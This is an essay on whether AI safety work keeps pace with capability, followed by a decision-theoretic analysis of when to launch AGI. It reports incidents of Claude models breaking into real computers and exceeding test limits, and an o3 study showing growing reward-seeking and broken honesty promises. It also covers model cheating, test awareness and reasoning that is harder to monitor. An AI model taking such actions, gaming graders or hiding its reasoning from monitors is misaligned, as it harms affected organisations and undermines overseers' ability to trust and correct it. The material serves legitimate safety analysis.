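On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers in three cases. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an evaluation partner had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts but left out some it should have included. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It found nothing else as serious.

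The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found similar behaviour when it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed in ways that affected real people and organisations. The models in all of these tests ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to released versions, so the incidents are better evidence of what the models will do when nothing stops them than of what ordinary users should expect.

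Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons towards a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in documents published with earlier models. It had learned about them by building systems, as the theory predicts, and then built a more capable system that still had them.

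A supporter of learning by building can point out that investigators found and studied these problems only because the systems existed, that the damage was limited, and that both companies changed their practices. A critic can answer that the companies found the problems after the systems had acted, and that the people affected had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Both are accurate. The events show that building teaches people things they couldn't have learned otherwise. But learning by building becomes a worse way to keep people safe as agents become more capable, because they can do more damage before anyone notices.

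### How much of the safety research AI can do

The best result so far in automated alignment research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one a single kind of bad behaviour to reduce in another model. The ten kinds included deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the safety scores and tried again. It also had to preserve most of the model's general ability, because otherwise it could have succeeded by producing a model that refused every request.

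Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect score. For example, a method that raised a model's honest behavior from 60 to 80 percent of test cases would close half the gap. The strongest methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the automated researchers had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

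Twenty-eight experienced human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the best automated ones. Giving the automated researchers human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

People still chose the ten failures and the benchmarks that defined success, set up the experiment, and decided which further tests would show that a fix was real. The agents did nearly all of the search for a fix, from reading papers to running the training.

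The comparison with people somewhat favors the AI. Eight hours is a short time for research, and the human methods were compared with the best of the automated ones, not with a typical attempt. But if an automated researcher can make many attempts cheaply, that is a real advantage, and a company would also do this and use the best result.

The bigger limitation is that the paper covers only well-characterised failures, which researchers can already measure. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says that common failures are measurable but that measuring the success of alignment research as a whole is extremely hard. Researchers have no benchmark for getting a model to reveal everything it knows, or for supervising work that no person understands. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous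 on such tasks, because people may not notice the mistakes these systems make.

Even with a benchmark, an automated researcher may find a way to raise the score without fixing the problem. According to a New Stack headline carried by Four Signals (2026), Claude tried to cheat 2.4 percent of the time. This low rate matters more when developers keep only the best-scoring result. If 2.4 percent were the chance of cheating on each attempt, 100 attempts would have a 91 percent chance of including at least one cheat (1 − 0.976¹⁰⁰). If a cheat scored highest, the developers would probably choose it. Tests that the automated researcher has never seen reduce this risk, which is why the experiment's extra benchmark and simulated conversations are so important.

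Automation has also helped with attacks on a company's own safeguards, where success is fairly easy to recognise. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to become at least as good as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined at finding weaknesses in its protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that an automated system met the goal on 6 October, after a comparison with outsiders' findings from April to September. Anthropic judged its own result, but it met a dated safety goal almost three months early, and AI companies have published few such results.

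### When a good score has the wrong cause

A model with better scores may not be a safer model, though all this work on benchmarks assumes it is. A model trained by reinforcement learning on an automatic grader's scores might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two models behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

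*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that had included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. The researchers used training instead of putting the same statements in a prompt because a capable model might have recognised the prompt as a test.

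They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. These are the shares of roughly 300 attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

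The late version was usually honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and usually dishonest when it believed that the grader rewarded dishonesty. Among copies that believed the grader rewarded honesty, the share of broken promises fell from 24 percent to 9 percent, so anyone who tested only those copies would have thought that training had improved the model. In 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users and developers, although the strength of the trend varied. In a separate experiment, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

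These were research versions of a fairly old model, and the released o3 also had safety training. But Højmark and colleagues explain why more training might not solve the problem. If developers penalise a model for lying, it may learn only that graders dislike lying in that kind of situation. A model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences gets the same high score as an honest one, so training has nothing to correct. The two models would behave differently when the grader makes mistakes or when nobody is grading.

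This weakens the case for having AI systems automate safety research by trying to raise benchmark scores, because an automated researcher could produce a better reward-seeker and honestly report success. It also affects the companies' claims about their models. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has only taught its models to do well on alignment benchmarks. She finds no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control.

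Højmark and colleagues' experiment is also good evidence for learning by building. It required versions of a commercial model from several stages of training, and developers can repeat it as a test during future training runs.

### What interpretability can and can't do

Interpretability researchers try to get round the limits of behavioural tests by studying the numbers inside a model while it works. They originally aimed to break a neural network into understandable parts and explain how the parts produce its behaviour, but a complete explanation proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team had largely shifted to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, according to Smith in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

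Turning a model's internal activity into words has gone better. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. To build a tool called the Jacobian lens, researchers calculate how a small change to each of those numbers would change the model's eventual output. They average the results over many pieces of text to get a fixed rule for translating a layer's numbers into words. If someone asks a model for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the lens might show "France" in a middle layer before the model answers "Paris".

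Some pieces of text give very noisy results, which spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced this problem by sorting the model's internal activity into clusters, calculating a separate translation for each, and combining the translations with weights that mostly exclude the bad clusters. The new version was better at showing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they asked readers to treat the result as preliminary.

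Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity to help monitor its deployed models, but Lindsey's team doesn't think these tools are reliable enough to be the main defence. Researchers can easily check whether a lens has found "France" because they know the missing step, whereas checking whether it has found a model's motive is much harder because nobody knows the right answer. A monitor can still be useful if it only points people to suspicious cases, but if it flags nothing, that is weak evidence that the model is safe.

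We increasingly need these tools because models' written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned the agents' motives by reading what the agents wrote. If future agents can plan a similar attack without writing much down, investigators will need interpretability to learn as much as they did in 2026.

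### Whether the warnings come in time

Anthropic rated the risk that its models' own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Writing the report led the company to revise its account of the dangers and to change its training so that models' written reasoning would be easier to monitor. By August 2026, the risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

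Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its rating by arguing that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), checked the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm as of July was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards and the alignment training. They called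 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

So METR and Anthropic agreed on the rating for different reasons, and the difference affects how long the rating will last. If a model is safe because its developers have aligned and contained it well, a somewhat more capable successor may be safe too. But protection that comes from a model being unable to cause a catastrophe weakens with every improvement the company makes.

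It is also getting harder to show that capabilities are limited. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to what the model could do. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because, on an open-ended task, it chose poorly what to measure and which information to prioritise. That judgement is reasonable, but judgements like it rest on less and less testing as models improve.

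Good behaviour is also harder to interpret when models can recognise tests. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage, and its main disagreement was that awareness of being tested might have weakened the company's alignment assessment. Anthropic's August report lists the same possibility among its limitations, along with the chance that a model's abilities or behaviour will change suddenly as it gets larger. A sudden change would be the worst case for anyone relying on warnings, because one model's test results would reveal little about the next model.

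Still, warnings did appear in 2026, and companies acted on them. Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their reinforcement learning after the incidents to improve safety. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had covered agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and, according to The Decoder, documented dozens more incidents. So far, the prediction that AI would seem perfectly safe until it caused a catastrophe has been wrong.

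But many of the warnings came late or did little good. Agents at OpenAI were using unsanctioned message boards about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and only because it was collecting transcripts for someone else. It also took eleven months to notice a gap in a system meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other lapses the company disclosed, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. In several of these cases, people had the evidence and the technology to understand it, but hadn't looked in the right place.

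Ordinary care could fix some of this quickly. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so competing companies can copy what works and outsiders can check the conclusions. Neither proposal needs a scientific breakthrough, but companies would have to spend time on old failures while their rivals work on new models.

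### How to tell who is ahead

The number of incidents is a poor measure of whether safety is gaining on capability. A company that runs ten times as many agents will probably have more incidents even if each agent is safer, and a company that improves its monitoring will find more of them. Scores on alignment benchmarks can rise because models have learned what graders like, a problem that Højmark and colleagues identified.

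A better measure would be the share of deliberately planted faults that a safety team can find. Researchers such as Højmark and colleagues already train models to have known faults so they can check their methods. Outside evaluators could plant faults in some copies of each new model, then give the safety team all the copies without saying which were faulty. The team would have a fixed amount of time and a limit on false alarms. If it found 80 of 100 faults in one generation of models, finding 90 in the next, more capable generation would mean that safety was gaining on capability, while finding 60 would mean that it was losing ground, however good the models' benchmark scores were. The main weakness is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so evaluators would have to keep inventing harder ones.

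Companies should therefore also report how long they take to notice real incidents. Anthropic took about seven months to find the one from January. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so seven months now allow roughly as much progress as 14 months did. Anthropic would have to find such incidents in half the time to catch them after the same amount of progress as before.

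## What delay costs and what it buys

If safety work is falling behind, slowing down would give it time to catch up and lower the chance of an existential catastrophe. But waiting has drawbacks too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and thinks a superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. It might also relieve a great deal of suffering and help prevent other catastrophes, such as a war or an engineered pandemic. And while careful developers wait, a careless one might build superintelligence first.

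One can compare these harms and benefits with fairly simple arithmetic, but the answer depends partly on facts nobody knows yet, such as how quickly safety work lowers the risk, and partly on whose lives one counts.

### A break-even rule

Start with people alive today, and count only their chance of living to enjoy a good outcome. Let p be the chance that launching AGI now kills everyone, and m the chance that a person dies of something else within a year. If developers launch now, the person's chance of a good outcome is 1 − p. If they wait a year, the person has to survive that year, and then the launch has to go well. If the year's safety work lowers p by an amount d, the chance becomes

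(1 − m)(1 − p + d).

This is better than 1 − p if d is greater than m(1 − p) / (1 − m). For most people m is so small that dividing by 1 − m makes almost no difference, so waiting a year pays if p falls by more than

m(1 − p).

With m = 1 percent and p = 20 percent, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.8 percentage points. A year's delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from 20 to 19 percent, but not if it lowers it only to 19.5 percent.

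The rule can lead developers to launch at a risk that most people would find appalling. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year. The first year removes 2 points, well above the threshold of 0.9 points, but the gains shrink as the risk falls. After about seven and a half years, the risk is 9 percent and another year would remove only 0.9 points, so developers following the rule would launch with a one in eleven chance of killing everyone.

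The rule also covers only the next year. If researchers made no progress for four years and then cut the risk from 20 to 5 percent in the fifth, waiting would fail the test in each of the first four years. But waiting all five years would give a 90 percent chance of a good outcome (0.99⁵ × 0.95), compared with 80 percent for launching immediately.

### What moves the threshold

Age makes an enormous difference. These are the thresholds when p is 20 percent:

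| Person | Chance of dying within a year | Fall in risk that justifies a year's wait |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy person aged 20–25 in a rich country | about 0.07% | 0.06 points |
| Average person in the world | about 0.75% | 0.6 points |
| Person aged 80 in a rich country | roughly 5% | about 4 points |

Suppose someone has a 50 percent chance of dying within the year. Launching now gives them an 80 percent chance of surviving, while waiting a year gives them at most 50 percent, even if the year's work removes the risk from AGI completely. A young person and a dying person could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still want different launch dates.

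The calculation so far gave no value to the year spent waiting, which most people would enjoy. If a successful launch would give people another V years of life on average, counting that year lowers the threshold to about m(1 − p) − 1/V. With m at 1 percent and p at 20 percent, the threshold falls from 0.8 percentage points to 0.73 if V is 1,400, to 0.3 if V is 200, and to zero if V is 125. It reaches zero at 125 because an 80 percent chance of 125 more years averages 100 years, which people already get with a constant death rate of 1 percent. The argument from deaths is therefore strong only if AGI would extend life a great deal or make it much better.

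If further work stops lowering the risk, each year of delay takes 0.8 percentage points off people's chance and gains them only that year. With a prize of 1,400 years, launching at once would then be best for them unless the risk was above about 93 percent, when never launching would be best. If only these factors matter, someone who thinks alignment research has stalled with the risk at 20 percent therefore has a reason to launch.

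Other dangers raise the threshold if AGI would prevent them. For example, a 0.1 percent chance each year of another catastrophe that kills everyone would be added to m, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.88 points.

Careless rivals can matter far more. Say there is a 10 percent chance that a rival launches during the year, with a 40 percent risk instead of 20. The careful developer would then have to lower its own risk by about 3.1 points for the wait to pay. This is an argument for speed only if launching first would actually stop the rival. The cost also disappears if the rival stops too, so a year's delay could be a bad choice for one company and a good one for all of them together, provided a halt could hold. (Goertzel's case for starting early, while computers were still slow, was partly an attempt to avoid this situation.)

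### When future generations count

Bostrom's earlier work is the best-known argument for putting safety first. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like an overwhelming case for speed. The galaxies near ours contain about 10¹³ stars, and Bostrom supposed that an advanced civilisation could support 10¹⁰ people around each. More than ten trillion potential lives would then be lost for every second of delay in settling them. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

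But galaxies last for billions of years, and people could realistically change when they settle them only by years or decades. If the resources last a billion years, a year's delay wastes a billionth of them, while a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction wastes a hundredth of them on average, as much as 10 million years of delay would. Bostrom concluded that someone who wants to maximise total well-being should try to minimise existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

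The break-even rule still holds if m is the share of the future that a year's delay wastes, instead of the share of people who die. With m at one billionth and p at 20 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by even a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

Delay should still end at some point, because something else might destroy civilisation in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger of launching AGI against the danger that builds up during a delay. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a launch risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. People who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk, since they also have limited time left to live. Binder therefore warned that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk, because a technique that halves the danger might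 persuade a selfish developer to launch years earlier.

One reply to Bostrom's 2003 argument is that nobody is harmed by never having existed, so potential people shouldn't count as victims of a delay or of extinction. Another is that the number of potential people is so large that it overwhelms every other consideration. The mathematician Olle Häggström sees a lot of merit in caring about the distant future, but he has come to think that it's an impractical detour when arguing about AI. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he asks why anyone should argue about people a million years from now when AI might kill everyone by 2030. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), a position paper from the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but want policymakers to concentrate on accountability instead of "Longtermist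 Abstractions".

Häggström's reply is persuasive when the risk of extinction is large and near, since eight billion deaths are reason enough to avoid it. But when the risk is moderate, leaving out future people changes the result, because the deaths that AGI might prevent are then numerous enough to weigh against it. Bostrom made this point in 2003, when he wrote that people who care mainly about those already alive would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of extinction.

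### When only existing people count

Bostrom worked out that balance in 2026. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die within decades if nothing changes. The choice therefore differs from Russian roulette, where a person can stay safe by not playing.

His simplest model offers only two choices, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, people have 40 more years on average. With it, he assumes their death rate would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

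(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

or if the risk is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

He then lets people wait while safety work lowers the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these as the best delays when people value all years of life equally:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
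|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only if the risk starts high and falls steadily but not quickly. If the risk falls very fast, a year or two is enough to remove most of it. If it falls very slowly, a short wait is also better, because people die during the delay and the risk barely drops.

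These delays depend a lot on the death rate. Bostrom uses a constant 2.5 percent a year because that gives an average of 40 more years of life. The actual rate is about 0.75 percent, since most deaths over the next 40 years won't come in the next few. His model therefore counts more than three times as many deaths as a short delay would cause. This matters most at middling risks. When a 20 percent risk falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's model gives a wait of eight months. With the actual death rate, waiting is still worthwhile after five years under the break-even rule. Another year would then cut the risk by 1.2 percentage points, and the threshold would be only 0.9 points even if the death rate of today's population had risen to 1 percent.

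The 97 percent limit depends just as much on valuing a year of life in the distant future the same as next year. If people value each year 3 percent less than the one before, 1,400 years are worth about 33 and 40 years are worth about 18, so the limit drops to 44 percent. Bostrom is right that most of his variations still give fairly short waits, but with a starting risk of 50 percent and no safety progress, this discounting changes the best choice from launching now to never launching.

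He also thinks the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to guess what it will be like, but once it does, they can examine it and use it in their work. He therefore expects safety research to progress very rapidly for weeks or months after AGI arrives, fast for about another year, and much more slowly after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then wait some months or a few years before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should use test results to decide when to deploy, though he assumes the tests would be better at identifying a terrible system than at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

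The advice assumes that developers can hold a dangerous system safely while they study it. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during tests, so some of the risk comes before deployment. The pause would also come when competition was strongest. Bostrom recognises that the leading company could wait only until a rival caught up, and that its lead is now a few months.

A longer pause enforced by governments could go wrong in other ways, such as by moving research into the military. It could also become permanent by accident. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they will see little harm in waiting, and their successors may feel the same. Because of these problems, Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

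### Replies to the surgery argument

The most common objection is that Bostrom's calculations leave out much of what existing people want. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit argued that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying. He agreed that people also care whether humanity survives, and said he was examining one part of ethics at a time, not giving his overall view.

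That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but a memorable slogan about surgery will probably reach more people than its qualifications. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to Bostrom publishing this half of the analysis first, since the other half might come too late. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. If he is right, the model leaves out something people care about deeply, or people are much more averse to risk than it assumes.

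Other commenters pointed out that some outcomes could be worse than death, such as a few people using AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The break-even rule counts a catastrophe only as the loss of the good outcome. If the bad outcome were as bad as the good one is good, the threshold in the first example would fall from 0.8 to 0.3 points, so waiting would be worthwhile much more often.

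There may also be safer ways to stop people dying. One commenter complained that Bostrom modelled safety progress in detail but treated medical progress without AGI as a side case. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would make longer waits worthwhile. In his example, if a treatment cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, people could wait 50 years and face only the risk of death that now builds up in less than ten. MIRI's draft treaty would allow narrow medical AI to continue, so a halt on general AI needn't stop this research. But no such treatment exists yet, and people who are old now may not live to receive one.

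### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept to become richer. In his first model, running an advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. One more year of AI therefore brings a gain of 10 percent of consumption and an expected loss of 6 percent (1 percent × 6), so the risk is worth taking in this model.

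As people get richer, they value life more compared with extra consumption. They should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times their consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain. The timing depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists describe with γ (gamma).

If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, however rich people already are. In that case, people should run the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as now, and accept a one in three chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, the value of extra consumption falls much faster as people get richer, so they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the expected loss is already 12 percent at the start,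 so they should never switch the AI on, even with γ at 1.

Jones's second model has a single risk at launch, after which AI either makes growth faster or produces a "singularity" with infinite consumption. It also allows AI to halve the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. These are the largest risks worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
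|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth is worth only a 7 percent risk because extra consumption adds little to well-being. Jones measures well-being as 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Life today scores 6, and infinite consumption would raise the score only to 7. People would be risking 6 to gain 1, which is worth it only if the risk is below one in seven, or about 14 percent. Consumption would grow by 2 percent a year even without AI, so the limit falls by half, to 7 percent.

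Longer life has a much larger effect because, in this model, extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Bostrom and Jones therefore both find that large risks are worth taking mainly when AI would greatly extend life. If γ is 2 or more, someone who expects AGI to make people rich but not much longer-lived should accept a risk of a few percent at most.

If AI halves the death rate, giving more weight to future generations raises the acceptable risk in Jones's model. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk from a singularity rises from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. Bostrom's 2003 conclusion seems to be the opposite because he considers a different choice. Jones compares using AI now with never using it, so refusing it would deprive all future people of longer lives. Bostrom compares an earlier date with a later one, so most future people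 get the benefits either way. Bostrom's comparison is better for deciding when to launch if waiting can make AI safer.

Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety investment and the option of waiting. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of people, though many people think the chance of extinction is worse. Houlden (2024) added ordinary growth without AI to the first model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, and in one case the best time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15.

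Houlden also tested a six-month pause that lowered a 1 percent yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. It helped only when the value of extra consumption fell slowly and either people cared a lot about the future or the pause achieved the larger reduction. In the best case it raised the value of the future by 3.27 percent, while losses in the other cases were around 0.4 percent. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, and the corrected search for the best pause length found worthwhile pauses that the original had missed.

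Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, extend Jones's approach to cases in which AI takes over and people die out immediately or later. They find that if people are realistically averse to risk, society should pay a great deal to lower the danger, and might do better to give up transformative AI altogether if some danger remained. The second conclusion reverses only if the benefit of getting richer has no upper limit, and even then society should pay a lot for safety.

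Spending on safety could lower the risk without a long wait. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the amounts people already pay to avoid danger, which imply that avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year (about $300 billion in the United States) to reduce AI risk, even if the welfare of future generations is ignored. In the break-even rule, this spending would make p fall faster, so developers could stop waiting sooner.

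### Whether a few people may decide for everyone

Häggström's main objection is that AI companies haven't asked permission from the people they might be putting at risk. A surgeon needs the patient's permission even for an operation that would clearly lengthen the patient's life. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. He thinks Sam Altman, by contrast, has asked very few, or perhaps none, of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI might be risking.

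In one famous precedent, some Manhattan Project physicists worried before the first atomic test in July 1945 that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They judged this very unlikely and went ahead without asking the public. In their 1946 report, they still called further work on the question "highly desirable". They were right about the atmosphere, but that doesn't show they were entitled to take the risk for everyone else.

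Häggström accepts that medical consent can't simply be extended to a whole planet. If every person had a veto, one refusal could stop any large project, including very useful ones, but without a veto some people will bear a risk they refused. He therefore asks for democratic consent from a well-informed public in elections where AI risk is a central issue, and says that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence also makes public support a condition for building it.

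One answer is that delay also affects people who never agreed to it. Someone with a fatal illness might gladly accept the risk of launching AGI, and die because others refused. But most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to rescue them, and a company that launches a dangerous system would be doing the killing. The dying person's claim is a good reason to hurry medical research and to include the sick in any vote, but a much weaker reason to let a company risk the lives of healthy people who said no.

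Consent also can't be necessary for every risk, however small. Häggström wouldn't object to a one in 10³⁰ chance of disaster, far less than the risk of crossing a street. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save people from other dangers. Häggström says present risks are much higher than he would accept, and he warns against applying a figure like Aaronson's to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

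People wouldn't learn what p is from a vote, and voters could get it badly wrong. But a vote would let people apply their own values to questions that Bostrom and Jones have to settle by assumption in their models, such as how much a very long life is worth and whether extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths. The delay might also do little harm. At a risk of 20 percent, a year spent preparing a vote would lower the average person's chance of a good outcome by about 0.6 percentage points, and safety researchers could use that year to lower the risk.
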